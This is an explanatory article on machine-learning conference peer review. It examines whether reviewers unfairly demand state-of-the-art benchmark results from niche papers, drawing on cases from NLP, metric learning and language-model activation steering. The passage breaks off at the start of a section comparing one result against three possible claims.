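# Niche research and benchmark expectations in machine-learning peer review

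## How machine-learning conferences choose papers

Machine learning is the study of computer systems that learn from data. Researchers in machine learning and in the neighbouring field of natural language processing (NLP), which deals with human language, publish mainly at large annual conferences. Before a conference accepts a paper, other researchers read it and recommend for or against it, a process called peer review. Conferences reject most submissions. Many authors complain that work on unusual subjects is rejected because it does not beat the best published results on a standard test. To judge that complaint, readers need to know how the selection works, what the standard tests are, and what counts as unusual.

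The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest, received 21,575 papers for its main programme in 2025 and accepted 5,290, or 24.52%, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). For the International Conference on Learning Representations, ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions and 5,355 acceptances, or 27.4%. But authors withdrew 5,042 papers, and ICLR accepted about 39% of the 13,763 that reached a decision. The appropriate rate depends on whether a withdrawal counts as a rejection. The number of submissions also keeps growing, and Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, put the next edition at more than 40,000 papers.

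### Why conferences and not journals

In most sciences a career rests on journal articles, but in computing it rests largely on conference papers, and the field's professional bodies have had to explain this to university committees for decades. The Computing Research Association (CRA) did so in an old memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. More recently, the CRA's *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) called conferences the field's primary venue, "on par with or preferred to journals".

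In *Beyond Journals*, Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues (2026) give three reasons for the shift. Companies can survey a year's main results in one place within a few days. Researchers meet, get quick reactions and find collaborators. Deadlines announced in advance make the process fast and predictable. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026), for example, set the full-paper deadline for May 6 and decisions for September 24, about twenty weeks later. But Tapolcai and colleagues concede that a process driven by deadlines cannot replace the long, detailed reviewing that journals do.

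Hiring committees, tenure committees and funders treat acceptance at a top conference as a signal of quality, according to *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025). Tapolcai and colleagues report that a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel needs a first-author paper at a conference in the highest category of CORE, a widely used ranking, before defending a thesis. In Hungary, by contrast, evaluators still count mostly journal articles, so a student there has to choose between papers that help at home and papers that help abroad.

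In explaining ICLR's submission policies for 2027, its chairs said that one purpose of peer review is to help institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power, since the real impact of research often takes years to show. If reviewers do reject unusual work for a bad reason, they may therefore reduce the author's chances of getting these, as well as delay the paper by a few months.

### One paper, from submission to decision

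Suppose a doctoral student writes a program that sorts product reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, and submits a paper about it to NeurIPS. The program is small enough to run on a cheap phone but somewhat less accurate than the best one available.

The NeurIPS (2026) handbook limits the main text to nine pages, which must not reveal who wrote it. Authors also declare a contribution type, meaning the kind of result the paper offers. Reviewers then bid by marking the papers they would like to read, and matching software uses those bids to assign papers. The match can be poor. After making their 2025 decisions, the NeurIPS chairs wrote that new topics were arriving faster than qualified reviewers for them, and that even experienced reviewers might struggle with some. The number of reviews varies by venue. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*, which govern a reviewing service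 shared by the main NLP conferences, require exactly three reviewers for each paper, while papers at ICLR 2026 had about four reviews each.

Each NeurIPS reviewer writes an assessment and rates quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4. The reviewer also gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The middle of the overall scale matters most for a paper like the student's. NeurIPS describes both a 3 (borderline reject) and a 4 (borderline accept) as a technically solid paper, and gives "limited evaluation" as an example of a weakness in both. The only difference is whether the reviewer thinks the weakness outweighs the strengths, so two reviewers who agree on every fact about the phone program can still disagree on whether to accept the paper.

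The reviews then go to an area chair, a researcher who handles a batch of papers and recommends a decision on each. With 1,663 area chairs for 21,575 papers in 2025, a batch averaged about thirteen. The area chair reads the paper and its reviews and writes a first summary, the meta-review, before the author replies. If the paper is neither hopeless nor a sure acceptance, the meta-review lists the questions that would decide the outcome. It should leave out unreasonable requests for more experiments. NeurIPS also asks area chairs to correct for bias at this point because, it says, unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't".

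The student can now respond to the reviews. At NeurIPS, the author may write up to 10,000 characters in reply to each review and may report new results, but may not submit a revised paper. The author, reviewers and area chair then discuss the paper, and afterwards the reviewers and area chair continue in private. ICLR lets authors update the manuscript during review, while the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the leading NLP conference, did not allow any new results. These rules determine whether an author can respond to a complaint about a missing comparison by running it and reporting the numbers, or can only argue that it was unnecessary.

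After the discussion, the area chair revises the meta-review and recommends acceptance or rejection. A senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs at NeurIPS, compares their recommendations and tries to hold them to one standard. The program chairs, who run the whole selection, settle the hard cases. The chairs do not decide on scores alone. In 2025, the NeurIPS program chairs often sided with area chairs who argued for a paper against its reviewers, and they also rejected some papers with high ratings after an area chair found a serious problem that the reviewers missed.

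Some conferences also set a quota. *Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) describes one. Area chairs made their recommendations without regard to the number of places. Senior area chairs then had to fit those recommendations to a target of about 22% for the main conference and 35% for Findings, a second and less prestigious level of acceptance. (The 35% seems to include the 22%, since only about 18% of direct submissions ended up in Findings, which was more than the program chairs had planned.) In a statistical model of the outcomes, the senior area chair's recommendation predicted the final decision far better than the area chair's did. A paper with good reviews and a favourable meta-review can therefore still be rejected, often without further explanation, because senior area chairs do not normally write feedback.

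The NeurIPS chairs, by contrast, wrote that they finished 2025 comfortably below the venue's capacity and that space "played a negligible role". The acceptance rate was still on par with previous years, although submissions had more than doubled since 2020. Rejected authors cannot easily tell whether a conference is applying a fixed quota or a consistent standard.

### Benchmarks, baselines and the state of the art

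A benchmark is a fixed dataset and a scoring rule for comparing different methods. For the student's problem, it might be 10,000 product reviews that people have labelled, with accuracy (the share a program labels correctly) as the score. Researchers often rank the results in a table called a leaderboard. The numbers in this one are invented.

| Method | Accuracy | Runs on a cheap phone |
|---|---|---|
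| Large neural network | 95.2% | No |
| Medium neural network | 93.9% | No |
| The student's program | 92.6% | Yes |
| Simple word counting | 87.0% | Yes |

The state of the art, or SOTA, is the best result published so far on the benchmark, here 95.2%. A baseline is any existing method that authors compare a new one against. The other three rows could all serve as baselines, and the choice matters because the student's program beats word counting by 5.6 points but trails the large network by 2.6.

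Reviewers can make two different demands of such a table. They may want the new program to reach the top of it, which makes sense if the student claims to have the most accurate classifier, but much less sense if the claim is only that this is the most accurate classifier that fits on a phone. They may also want a stronger baseline. Perhaps someone could compress the medium network until it also ran on a phone, and it might still score 93%. A reviewer who asks for that comparison is testing the student's claim, not asking the student to beat the state of the art, and the result could lead to the paper's rejection. Authors who complain about benchmark expectations do not always distinguish between the two demands.

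### Four meanings of "niche"

A niche paper is one that is unusual for its venue in any of several ways. ACL Rolling Review publishes a list of reviewer heuristics, which are quick rules used in place of a full judgment, and asks reviewers to check their own reviews for them. Four kinds of niche work can be inferred from that list.

The list includes the objection that an unpopular topic is "too niche", with the reply that a paper may contribute a great deal to a narrow subfield. Topics vary widely in popularity. At ACL 2023, the track for applications of NLP received 354 direct submissions, and the track for phonology, morphology and word segmentation received 21.

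Reviewers may also object that a paper uses an unfashionable method instead of a preferred technique such as deep learning, the many-layered neural networks that now dominate the field.

Reviewers of papers on languages other than English raise a different objection, that the findings may not carry over to other languages. ACL Rolling Review replies that the same is true of work tested only on English, which rarely draws the complaint. Rogers and colleagues attribute this to the "default" status of English. They add that a reviewer who does not know the language may miss real mistakes. Papers on languages other than English accounted for 1,167 of the 12,606 reviews at ACL 2023, about 9%.

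Last, a paper may make an uncommon type of contribution. Authors at ACL 2023 labelled 61.5% of submissions as engineering experiments, which include most attempts to improve on the state of the art. They labelled 3.8% as theory and 2.1% as reproduction studies, which repeat earlier work to check the results. A reviewer used to engineering experiments may look for things that rarer kinds of paper have no reason to contain, such as experimental results in a position paper, which argues for an opinion.

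A paper can be niche in one of these senses and ordinary in the others. If the student's program relies on a technique that few people still use, the paper is niche only in method, because sorting English product reviews is a popular problem and building a better classifier is the most common kind of contribution. A paper on training a standard neural network to sort product reviews in Yoruba is niche only in language. A replication of the experiment behind the top leaderboard result is niche only in contribution type. A paper on using a standard network to predict honey yields from English-language beekeeping records is niche only in topic.

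A demand for benchmark results means something different in each case. An old method applied to a popular problem will be compared with many others on a leaderboard, and the best of them will be strong. There may be no benchmark for honey yields. The Yoruba paper may have a benchmark in English but nothing comparable in Yoruba, and the reproduction study has no new method to rank. If all of these are counted together as "niche papers", a comparison of acceptance rates could miss a penalty on one kind because another kind does well.

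Niche also differs from novel. A novel paper adds something that researchers did not know, whereas a niche paper is uncommon at the venue where it was submitted. A new way of training large language models can be both highly novel and entirely mainstream, while a routine classifier for a language that already has several is niche but not very novel. A paper can also be novel without a new method. In its guidance on contribution types, NeurIPS (2026) counts new insight from evaluating existing methods as original work. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers that more novel papers tend to be harder to publish, so an author whose paper is both niche and novel will find it hard to know which of the two put the reviewers off.

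A niche paper, in any sense of the term, is most vulnerable when reviewers judge importance. ICLR's chairs separate correctness, which they call mostly objective, from significance, which they call entirely subjective and a matter of a community's shared taste. ACL 2023 used a similar division in its review form, with separate scores for soundness and excitement. Any sound paper was supposed to get into some ACL venue, and excitement was meant to decide which papers reached the main conference. An author can answer a doubt about soundness with evidence but has little to say to a reviewer who finds the subject dull.

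### Three explanations for the same rejection

Suppose the student's paper is rejected, and one review complains that the program falls short of the state of the art. There are three common interpretations. The first is that the reviewer was short of time or unfamiliar with the problem, and relied on the leaderboard instead of judging the paper. The second is that the reviewer made a fair demand, because a new method is worth little until its authors have compared it with the strongest alternatives. The third is that the complaint explains very little about the rejection, because reviewers disagree so much, and so many papers are borderline, that another set of reviewers might well have accepted it.

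One rejection cannot show which reading is right, but the three predict different patterns across thousands of rejections. The first step is to measure how often reviewers demand state-of-the-art results, and whether they do so even when authors never claimed the best score. If the shortcut is common and affects decisions, conferences should also accept niche papers less often than comparable mainstream ones, whereas chance and crowding alone should hurt both about equally. Sound niche papers repeatedly ending up in Findings, workshops or specialist journals would suggest a lasting preference, while acceptance at an equally selective conference on the second try would suggest luck. Conferences have also begun to change their rules. Telling reviewers not to insist on state-of-the-art results should help niche authors if the shortcut was holding them back, but should do little if the demand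 was fair or the outcome was mostly noise.

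## The view that reviewers use benchmark results as a shortcut

Rogers and Augenstein (2020) make the strongest case for this view in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?* Both worked on NLP at the University of Copenhagen, and Rogers later co-wrote the program chairs' report on ACL 2023. They attribute bad reviews to the task conferences set, which they argue nobody could do well, rather than to lazy or spiteful people. They say reviewers cope by using quick rules, such as checking whether the paper beats the state of the art.

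### Why reviewers need a shortcut

Rogers and Augenstein treat peer review as an annotation task, in which people label or score examples. NLP researchers run such tasks all the time and know that the labels are good only if the question is clear, everyone understands it the same way, and people have a reason to take care.

A conference that wants the best quarter of its submissions needs to rank thousands of papers by merit. Rogers and Augenstein borrow a hypothesis from the computer scientist Thomas Anderson, who suggested in 2009, based on citation counts, that merit follows a Zipf distribution. In the simplest version, the second-best paper has half the merit of the best and the third-best has a third. Suppose that a conference accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and that the best one scores 100. The tenth then scores 10, the 250th scores 0.400 and the 251st scores 0.398. The lowest-ranked accepted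 paper is less than half a percent better than the highest-ranked rejected one, a difference no reviewer could detect.

Citations are an odd basis for this, since Rogers and Augenstein themselves say that a paper's impact depends on how niche its topic is and how hard its authors promote it. But the argument does not need a Zipf distribution, because with thousands of submissions, the papers on either side of the cutoff will be nearly equal under almost any distribution. An estimate of how many papers are too close to the cutoff for reviewers to separate would be more useful, but Rogers and Augenstein do not give one.

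The papers also differ in kind, so an area chair may have to choose between a dataset and a proof, or between a paper with a thin evaluation and one with few applications. In 2006 the organisers of SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference, settled the easy cases first and then gave the disputed papers up to nine extra reviewers. The people who discussed those papers were reportedly "nearly driven insane" by the comparisons. The extra reviews did not help them because they had no agreed way to weigh one strength against another.

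Reviewers are unpaid and have perhaps a few hours for each paper. *How Can We Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, a version of the argument that the same two authors wrote for the magazine The Gradient, describes a habit of "review-to-reject": once reviewers have found a reason for a low score, they can move on to their next task. The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel gives a similar account in *Throwback Thursday* (Raffel, 2026), an essay he wrote in 2021 and left unpublished for almost five years. He describes overloaded volunteers who skim a paper and ask whether it gets state-of-the-art results or whether the algorithm seems fancy enough.

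The last step comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that people often replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. Reviewers have to judge how good a paper is, which is hard. Rogers and Augenstein suspect that many instead ask whether they can see an obvious way to improve it, or whether they would have made the same choices themselves. The SOTA check fits the same pattern. A reviewer can look at a table to see whether the student's program for cheap phones scores above 95.2%, but deciding whether it deserves publication requires thinking about who needs it, what else would run on such a phone, and what other researchers could learn from the design. A reviewer who only checks the score may sincerely believe that they have judged the paper.

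### The list of heuristics

Rogers and Augenstein list ten of these habits. Most penalise papers that do not look like the standard NLP paper of 2020, which reported a higher score from a deep neural network trained on English text.

Their position on SOTA results is milder than the slogan "reject if not SOTA" might suggest. They agree that an engineering paper should improve significantly on earlier methods, but they object to counting only predictive performance as improvement, since a method may also need less data or computing power, or be easier to interpret. The phone program would still have to improve on earlier methods, but it could do so in size or speed. Leaderboard rank can also be a poor guide to which method is more accurate. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which standard statistical methods could not establish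 which model was better in half of the comparisons between deep neural networks in NLP.

They argue that narrow topics suffer because a fashionable topic becomes the model for an acceptable paper. More than 150 studies analysed or modified BERT, a language model from Google, within about two years of its release. At the other extreme, they say reviewers mark down work on historical text normalization unless it somehow uses BERT. This task converts old spellings into modern ones, so that people can search old documents and software can analyse them. For instance, an old English letter might contain "ther", and the program has to work out whether the writer meant "their" or "there".

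It is hard to say what beating the state of the art would mean in historical text normalization. Bollmann (2019), in *A Large-Scale Comparison of Historical Text Normalization Systems*, found no consensus on the best method, because earlier studies had used different datasets and scoring methods and had reached different conclusions. Bollmann then compared the main types of system on ten datasets in eight languages. A program that left every word unchanged would have been right 85% of the time on one of the Slovene datasets and 18% of the time on the Hungarian one, so a score means little to a reviewer who does not know the dataset. An older statistical method was significantly more accurate than the neural networks on four datasets and significantly less accurate on only one, so a reviewer would have had no good evidence for rejecting a paper on this task because it avoided deep learning.

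Rogers and Augenstein call the penalty on languages other than English "indefensible" because, as ACL Rolling Review also argues, work tested only on English is no more general. A reviewer could reply that more people would use the English version. That may be true, but a claim about how many people benefit needs a different defence from a claim that the result will not generalise.

Papers without deep learning may look as if they belong at another conference, which puts theory, linguistics and interdisciplinary work at a disadvantage. Reviewers also tend to mark down simple solutions because the authors seem not to have done enough work.

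NLP depends on labelled data, yet Rogers and Augenstein say that reviewers routinely reject resource papers, which offer a dataset or other language materials, simply for being resource papers. Reviewers may also mark one down because its dataset is not the largest, which applies the SOTA rule to size instead of accuracy.

Several of these habits can count against the same paper. For example, a paper might present a collection of old Estonian parish records with modern spellings added by hand. The topic is narrow, the records are not in English, the contribution is a dataset, and the authors may not have trained a neural network. A hurried reviewer could reject the paper for any of these reasons without checking whether the spellings are right.

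### Papers with nothing to compare against

Rogers and Augenstein expect reviewers who judge by leaderboards to be a problem even for a paper with no leaderboard. Clear predecessors and a table of scores give a reviewer somewhere to start. A completely new idea is harder to judge, so the reviewer is more likely to use a quick rule and can object to the paper because it has no such table.

*Quantitative Evaluation Isn't Everything* (2020), an essay by a researcher in computer graphics and vision, describes one such case. The researcher and colleagues submitted a paper on GANSpace, a set of tools for exploring and controlling image-generating programs, to the vision conference ECCV, with a large collection of pictures and video. The reviewers rejected it, largely because it had no quantitative evaluation. They did not say what to measure, and no relevant baseline existed at the time. NeurIPS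 accepted the paper later that year.

The same essay describes a paper on estimating human motion, for which a benchmark did exist. The data that the benchmark treated as correct contained errors of the kind the new method removed, so the method produced more realistic movement but scored no better than its predecessors. Some reviewers at CVPR, another vision conference, looked only at the scores. ECCV accepted the paper after the authors added results on one more benchmark. Both accounts come from an author describing their own rejections, and since both papers were accepted on a later attempt, luck could also explain the rejections. The essay also calls benchmarks crucial for problems where many methods already compete on a clear measure, such as estimating depth in an image.

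New work may also suffer when conferences average reviewers' scores. In *Reviewing the Reviewers*, Kenneth Church (2005), a former president of the ACL, argued that reviewers favor safe papers on familiar topics and that conferences should stop averaging votes. In a sequel fifteen years later, Church gave the example of a boring paper with three scores of 7 out of 10, which beats an interesting paper with one advocate, one supporter and one abstention. To illustrate with invented scores, if the advocate gives the interesting paper a 9, the supporter a 7, and the third reviewer, who does not know the subject, a cautious 4, it averages 6.7, below the boring paper's 7.

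Church argues that a paper needs an advocate and a supporter, and that most negative votes should count as abstentions, and so would accept the second paper and reject the first. Such a rule would help niche papers more than mainstream ones, because a niche paper is more likely to be assigned to a reviewer outside its field. Conferences do not simply average reviewers' scores, so a niche paper with one enthusiastic reviewer may still get in if the area chair agrees.

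### Church and the founding of EMNLP

According to Church, conservative reviewing had already split the field once. In the early 1990s, ACL rejected excellent papers on statistical methods, which were then new to the study of language. Church and others responded by starting the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). It set its submission deadline immediately after ACL announced decisions, and papers ACL had rejected were often strong contenders for EMNLP's best paper award. By 2020, Church considered EMNLP just as conservative as ACL.

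In the early 1990s, the outsiders were people who wanted to test methods on data. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 NLP researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, and the senior ones remembered an earlier ACL community in which people showed small demonstrations and judged them by eye. Many dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s, so the reviewers who drove Church's colleagues away can hardly have been relying on leaderboards. This fits the idea that reviewers compare each submission with whatever is normal at the time. It also suggests that without benchmarks, reviewers would find other reasons to reject unusual work.

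Church also recalls a committee meeting from around 2000. After the first pass through the submissions, Church suggested checking how countries with five or fewer papers had done. The committee had rejected all 42 papers from such countries in Europe and every paper from such countries in Asia, which then included China. If each of the 42 European papers had had a one-in-five chance of acceptance, roughly the usual rate, all of them would be rejected about once in 12,000 times, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. Weaker papers could have produced the same pattern, but when the committee looked again, it found non-native English and novel topics, both of which reviewers dislike.

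### What the shortcut may do to research

If a high score is the surest way into a conference, researchers will put their effort into high scores. Rogers and Augenstein say that this feeds an arms race for computing power and for pre-training data, the huge collections of text from which language models learn. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that rewarding performance gains too heavily makes access to computing power a condition of publishing. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer scientists for *The Trust Paradox* (2026). Reviewers had asked one of them why the work did not use a larger model, which the researcher had no means of running.

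If reviewers expect a comparison with the latest model, experiments can also be out of date by the day of submission, as Rogers and Augenstein complain. A student might spend months on a careful comparison and then see a stronger system appear a week before the deadline. The student can rerun the experiments or hope that no reviewer has noticed the new system. More systems may appear in the months before the decision.

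Many of the researchers who spoke to Gururaja and colleagues thought that the field rewarded only benchmark results, and some said that this led people to look for tricks that raise scores instead of studying how models work. One said that anyone who tries to break with the current paradigm will get bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days". But others were grateful that benchmarks had given people a common basis for exchanging ideas and had helped the field drop elegant methods that did not work. The *Position* paper on negative results conjectures that many interesting ideas go unpursued, but nobody can count the projects that researchers never began.

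### How much of this rests on experience

Rogers and Augenstein offer little measured evidence for their view. They introduce their two substitute questions with "we suspect" and "in our experience", and they credit conversations, blog posts and tweets for much of the material. Their only figures on how a heuristic might affect acceptance compare long and short papers at three NLP conferences in 2020.

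| Conference | Long papers accepted | Short papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| EMNLP | 24.6% | 16.7% |
| ACL | 25.4% | 17.6% |
| COLING | 35.5% | 27.7% |

They think the gap arises because a short paper leaves more out, so reviewers can always think of something to add. The gap is about eight points each time. But authors may also submit their less developed work as short papers, and the figures have no bearing on SOTA results or niche topics. The paper also misreports a 2014 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees reviewed the same submissions. It says the committees disagreed on 57% of papers, but that figure is a share of accepted papers, as the version in The Gradient correctly states.

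Rogers and Augenstein's partial answer is that hardly anyone had collected the data. They found only four conference papers about peer review in the ACL's archive, and say that NLP reviewers do not readily accept such work as NLP. Others have reported the same problem with benchmark results. ACL-IJCNLP's *Reviewing Advice* (2021) acknowledged that some reviewers at earlier conferences had given low scores to any system that fell short of the state of the art. All three NLP researchers in Sadeghi and colleagues' study said that reviewers expect a comparison with state-of-the-art models, while the four who worked on human–computer interaction, systems or privacy reported no such pressure. Three people is a very small sample, though, and reviewers who expect a comparison may not require the new method to win it.

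Rogers and Augenstein show that a SOTA result is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good paper. But a shortcut can lead reviewers to reject some good papers and accept some bad ones and still be right most of the time. To show that this one does harm, they would need to know how many good papers reviewers reject because of it, and whether tired reviewers would reject fewer without it.

### What the shortcut view predicts

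If the view is correct, reviewers from outside a paper's narrow area should demand state-of-the-art results more often than specialists do, even from authors who never claimed them. This is because Rogers and Augenstein expect people to rely on heuristics most when they are not experts. The gap in acceptance rates between niche papers and equally sound mainstream ones should also be widest near the cutoff, because reviewers do not need a shortcut to recognise a terrible paper or a brilliant one.

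That difference could be quite small, as a model from Church's 2005 article helps to show. In the model, a fifth of papers deserve acceptance and each paper gets three votes. Seventy percent of reviews are correct, and the rest are random votes that accept one paper in five. A deserving paper then gets at least two favourable votes about 85% of the time. If the reviewers who vote at random instead always voted against niche papers, the figure for a deserving niche paper would fall to 78%. A study of a few hundred papers could easily miss a drop of about seven percentage points.

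Rogers and Augenstein doubt that telling reviewers to avoid heuristics will be enough, because people rely on them whenever they are unsure. They cite the AI conference AAAI, whose reviewers often ignored its 2013 instructions for combining separate ratings into an overall score. They would rather change the task by matching reviewers to papers better, dropping the overall score, and using separate forms and acceptance quotas for different types of paper. They think Findings leaves these types as hard to compare as before. If they are right, forbidding reviewers to demand SOTA results could change little, even though the shortcut was the real problem. Separate quotas for datasets or theory, by contrast, should then make a visible difference.

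## The view that comparison with the strongest methods is a fair demand

A reviewer who asks for a comparison with the best existing method may want to know whether the paper is right. Most papers that present a new method at least imply that somebody should use it, and whether they should depends on what else they could use. If the student compared the phone program only with word counting, readers could not tell whether a compressed medium network would be better.

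A shared benchmark lets strangers check such a claim. They can download the same 10,000 reviews, run the student's program and see whether it gets 92.6% of them right. Without a benchmark, readers have to rely on examples the authors picked or on the authors' reputation, which helps famous laboratories more than newcomers.

Reviewers also have a good reason to distrust the baselines that authors choose. Authors may spend months tuning their own method and only an afternoon tuning the baseline, which can exaggerate the gap between the two even when nobody cheats.

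### False progress in metric learning

In metric learning, researchers train a program to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that images of the same thing get similar lists. A shop could use this to find products that look like a customer's photograph. Much of the research concerns the loss function, the formula that measures how badly the program performs during training. The contrastive loss, from 2006, is lower when matching images get similar lists and other images get different ones. Later papers proposed many replacements, and many of those papers reported relative improvements of more than 100% over it.

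*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that most of the reported progress in metric learning was not real. Some of the low scores for the contrastive loss seemed to come from a 2016 paper that had implemented it badly. A batch of 32 images has 496 possible pairs, but that implementation would have learned from only 16 of them. In most later papers, researchers copied the low scores instead of running the old method themselves.

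Authors also changed several things at once. One widely cited paper from 2017 used the network ResNet50 and compared its results with methods built on a weaker network, GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 found a correct match for 48.7% of images on a benchmark of bird photographs, against 41.1% for GoogleNet. In most papers, authors also chose settings by checking accuracy on the test data, which inflates the final score.

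Musgrave and colleagues then tested 13 loss functions on three benchmarks, using the same network, image processing and automatic search for good settings. They repeated each final training run ten times. On the birds, the contrastive loss from 2006 came first when they combined the outputs of four trained copies, with a correct top match for 68.1% of images. With single copies, a newer loss led by less than half a point. The contrastive loss reached 81.8% on cars, against 85.5% for the best newer loss, and 73.1% on products, against 76.2%. Someone building a search engine for cars might well want the extra 3.7 points, but that gain is far smaller than a doubling.

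The false gains misled people who were choosing a method. Papers also often explained why their new loss worked better, and Musgrave and colleagues point out that these explanations must be wrong where the gain wasn't real.

The episode also poses a problem for reviewers who insist on comparisons. Metric-learning papers passed review with plenty of tables comparing methods, but they lacked a properly tuned version of an old method. A reviewer looking at the top of a leaderboard would not have thought to request one, even though the strongest baseline may be a method that everybody believes they have already beaten.

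Two years earlier, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) had described similar problems elsewhere in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. In one of their examples, researchers credited new network designs with a series of improvements that came from better tuning. When the designs were tuned equally, the LSTM, a design for processing sequences that had hardly changed since 1997, ranked first. In another example, simple programs outperformed complicated networks on a test of reading comprehension, and 73% of the questions could be answered from a single sentence. Lipton and Steinhardt deliberately took their examples from established researchers they admired, so the paper shows that good researchers make these mistakes but not how often.

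Lipton and Steinhardt put some of the blame on peer review. Reviewers prize technical novelty, so authors have a reason to present gains from tuning as a new design. Authors often propose several changes together without an ablation study, which would remove the changes one at a time to see which matter. But ablation sometimes takes too much computing power, and Lipton and Steinhardt call it neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. For example, researchers discovered that tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network when they were probing existing networks and had no new method to compare.

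### Steering a language model or just asking it

A more recent case concerns methods that were themselves fashionable. A language model computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. Researchers found that they could push a model's text towards a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, by adding a suitable list of numbers to the activations, a method called activation steering. Some of them got these lists from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break activations down into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. A reviewer could have asked the obvious question of why they didn't just tell the model to mention the bridge.

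In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested that alternative on two versions of Google's Gemma-2 model, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They steered each model at two layers, with 500 concepts per layer. Methods that needed training got 144 examples per concept. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and they put it before the user's request.

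They then gave the models ten ordinary requests for each concept. A language model acting as judge gave every reply 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for answering the request and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A fluent reply that mentions bridges throughout but ignores the request therefore scores zero. For each activation method, Wu and colleagues used half of the requests to find the best steering strength and the other half to measure the result.

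| Method | Average steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (further training of the model), three versions | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a new activation method by Wu and colleagues | 0.543 |
| Adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

The ranking changed when the task was to detect a concept in a text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the difference between average activations scored 0.942 and prompting scored 0.929, while sparse autoencoders again did badly, at 0.695. A comparison with prompting would therefore hurt a paper that proposed using average activations to steer a model, but slightly help one that proposed using them to detect concepts.

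Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that Wu and colleagues had chosen the wrong features, because some features respond to a concept in the input but barely affect what the model writes. When they kept only features with a strong effect on the output, the score at one layer of the larger model was 0.546, compared with 0.191 in AxBench. The filter accounts for only part of the improvement, since their own setup scored 0.293 without it. Prompting scored 1.075 in the same setting. In another reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features using the tags that people attach to questions on the Stack Exchange websites. This brought sparse autoencoders close to one of the fine-tuning methods but left them below prompting.

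Jørgensen and Hansen also accept that comparison with prompting matters for most practical uses, though it can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. Someone who wants to control a model has no reason to care how much work went into making the easier option good. They see more value in steering as a research tool. If turning up a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably right, and a prompt cannot provide that evidence.

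*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), a follow-up from the AxBench group, suggests that AxBench may have put methods that need training at a disadvantage. AxBench chose the training requests for each concept by genre (text, code or mathematics), so the test might include kinds of request that these methods had not been trained on. Prompting needs no training and would not have this problem. This is only a hypothesis, but authors should be able to raise this kind of objection when a reviewer's comparison goes against them.

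Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, used a comparison with prompting to improve activation steering. They measured how a prompt changes a model's activations and found large changes at some words and almost none at others, whereas most steering methods apply the same strength at every word. They then trained a steering method to imitate the prompt's effect. A version that adjusts only one layer still scored below prompting on AxBench, but one that adjusts every layer scored higher than prompting, by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller model and by 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger. However, the smaller model's replies were noticeably less relevant to the request.

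That lead did not hold up in a broader test. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on 15 measures covering knowledge, mathematics, safety and text quality. On both Gemma-2 models, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. So a paper that presents steering as a better general way to control a model still needs to include prompting as a comparison. But steering lets users adjust the strength of an effect gradually, which prompting does not, so a paper about fine adjustment could reasonably put more weight on other comparisons.

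### Standards that differ between communities

Reviewers can also defend the demand for comparison with the strongest methods as the custom of their field. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) set out this argument in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* before answering it. Areas of machine learning have different standards for novelty, rigour and impact, and perhaps they should. A theory paper depends on its proofs, while an empirical paper depends on the range of its experiments. Holding both to one standard, or expecting a conference to accept both at the same rate, would impose an artificial uniformity. On this view, researchers in image classification may rightly expect a leaderboard comparison even if researchers in another area do not.

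Xu and colleagues agree with much of this and do not want equal acceptance rates. They object that a conference puts all these judgments on one numerical scale, although the same score goes with different chances of acceptance in different topics, and nobody records how to convert scores between topics. They want each community to publish the criteria it considers essential, so that authors can find out, before running their experiments, which comparisons reviewers will expect.

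But the argument from custom does little to justify the demands that niche authors complain about. It supports judging an image classifier by the standards of image classification, but not applying those standards to a collection of Estonian parish records. A community's customs can also be bad. In metric learning, for example, researchers customarily copied old baseline scores and chose settings on the test data.

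### One comparison and three claims

Suppose a researcher builds a small model that modernises old spellings. On a collection of old letters that experts have corrected by hand, it gets 91.0% of words right. A reviewer points out that a large general language model gets 93.5% (both numbers are invented). How much the gap matters depends on what the paper claims.

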